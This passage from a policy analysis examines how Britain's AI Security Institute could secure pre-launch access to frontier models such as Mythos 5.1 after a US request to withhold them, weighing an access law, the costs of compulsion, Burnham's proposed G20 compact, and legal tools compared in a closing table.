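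Ministers could try to use the 1980 Act again, but it would be less effective for an AI model. John Brown had its turbines in Scotland and wanted to sell them. Mythos 5.1 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the company can close AISI's account from California. A British order could forbid Anthropic's London office from following American instructions, but AISI could still lack access to the model.

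An informal request does not create this conflict, and a British access law would help most in such cases. In September Anthropic could have told ONCD that British law required it to share Mythos 5.1 and that no American law prevented it. ONCD would then have had to give way or persuade the Commerce Department to issue an order. Anthropic could have challenged that order in court, where doubts about using export controls this way would have helped its case.

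The White House might have chosen the order, since it had already issued one in June. An access law might therefore replace some quiet delays with fewer but more damaging public disputes. That would improve accountability but might not help AISI's testers.

### Whether compulsion would cost AISI cooperation

Some supporters of AI legislation do not want AISI to have regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that such powers "would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It proposes instead making AISI an independent organisation that develops tests and supports outside assessments.

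The worry is reasonable because developers have given AISI more than a law could easily specify, including unfinished models and internal security information. Engineers who trust the testers may mention a strange result before anyone asks. If those testers could trigger a fine, the company's lawyers might check each message and let through only what the law required.

Byrne's committee tries to avoid this by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, while AISI supplies technical evidence. This may not reassure developers much, because if the regulator can delay a launch over something AISI found, a company has as much reason to be careful with AISI as if the two were one body. The arrangement would work better if the regulator used its access power only when a company withheld a model, and left the details of ordinary testing to AISI and the developer.

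The October hearing gives some idea of how the companies would react. Anthropic and OpenAI, which reportedly received the White House request, supported mandatory rules. But neither is reported to have endorsed a duty to give models to AISI, and a company can support regulation in general while resisting a rule that affects it. Google DeepMind did not support a mandatory framework, although it has made AISI the firmest promise of access. It may see little need for a law that requires what it already does, or it may want to keep the option of ending that access.

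The objection also assumes that voluntary cooperation would otherwise continue. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September.

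Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather reduce AISI's dependence on early access than compel developers to provide it. They suggest that AISI help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and build on Inspect, its open-source testing software, which institutes in other countries already use. The pair cite projections of up to $276 billion for the global AI assurance market by 2030, so demand for such firms may be large. These measures would make AISI useful whatever the White House did, but they would not replace early tests of closed models, because British testing firms also need the developer's permission.

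### Burnham's proposals

According to LBC, a reporter asked Narayan in October whether British safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the US, and he replied that the government would go further than its allies where it needed to protect the public. The prime minister's proposals of 30 November rely mostly on international agreement. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants countries to agree. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

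The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to addressing AISI's problem, but it leaves open who chooses the experts and whether they see a model before launch. Burnham's office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not announce a legal right of access for AISI. The bill would require essential services, data centres and IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That might help Britain respond to an attack that used Mythos 5.1, but it would not have given AISI the model.

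Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain will host on 27–28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Byrne's committee wants more detail by mid-February, including objectives for cooperation on access to models. MPs also said negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

The main obstacle is the United States government, which made the September request. The country belongs to the G20, which works by consensus and issues declarations that are not legally binding. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and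 smart president.

Even a compact that Trump signed might not have prevented September's request, because the guardrails Burnham described apply mainly to developers. To protect AISI, governments would also have to make promises to each other. A government that wanted to test a model first could agree to tell the other institutes in writing, give a date when its exclusive access would end, and explain any extension. The US could have accepted those terms in September and still tested Mythos 5.1 before the British did.

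The table compares these tools, and includes proposals as well as existing powers.

| Tool | Holder | What it reaches | Does it bind the developer? | Does it bind the US government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and orders for papers | Commons committees | Witnesses and documents in Britain | Yes in Britain, with weak sanctions | No |
| Subpoenas | Congressional committees | American companies, officials and records | Yes | Yes, subject to claims of privilege |
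| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Safety frameworks, reports on outside evaluation, protection for some staff | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York State | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | No |
| British freedom of information law | Anyone who makes a request | Records of British public bodies, with exemptions | No | No |
| American freedom of information law | Anyone who makes a request | Records of federal agencies, with exemptions | No | Yes, except some White House offices |
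| AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | European Commission | Information about models on the EU market, and access to them | Yes, with large fines | No |
| Proposed AI Safety and Security Bill | A new British regulator | Safety claims, evaluators' access, training and deployment | Yes, if Parliament passes it | No |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Shared principles on control, transparency and independent checks | Not directly | Only politically, and only if it agrees |
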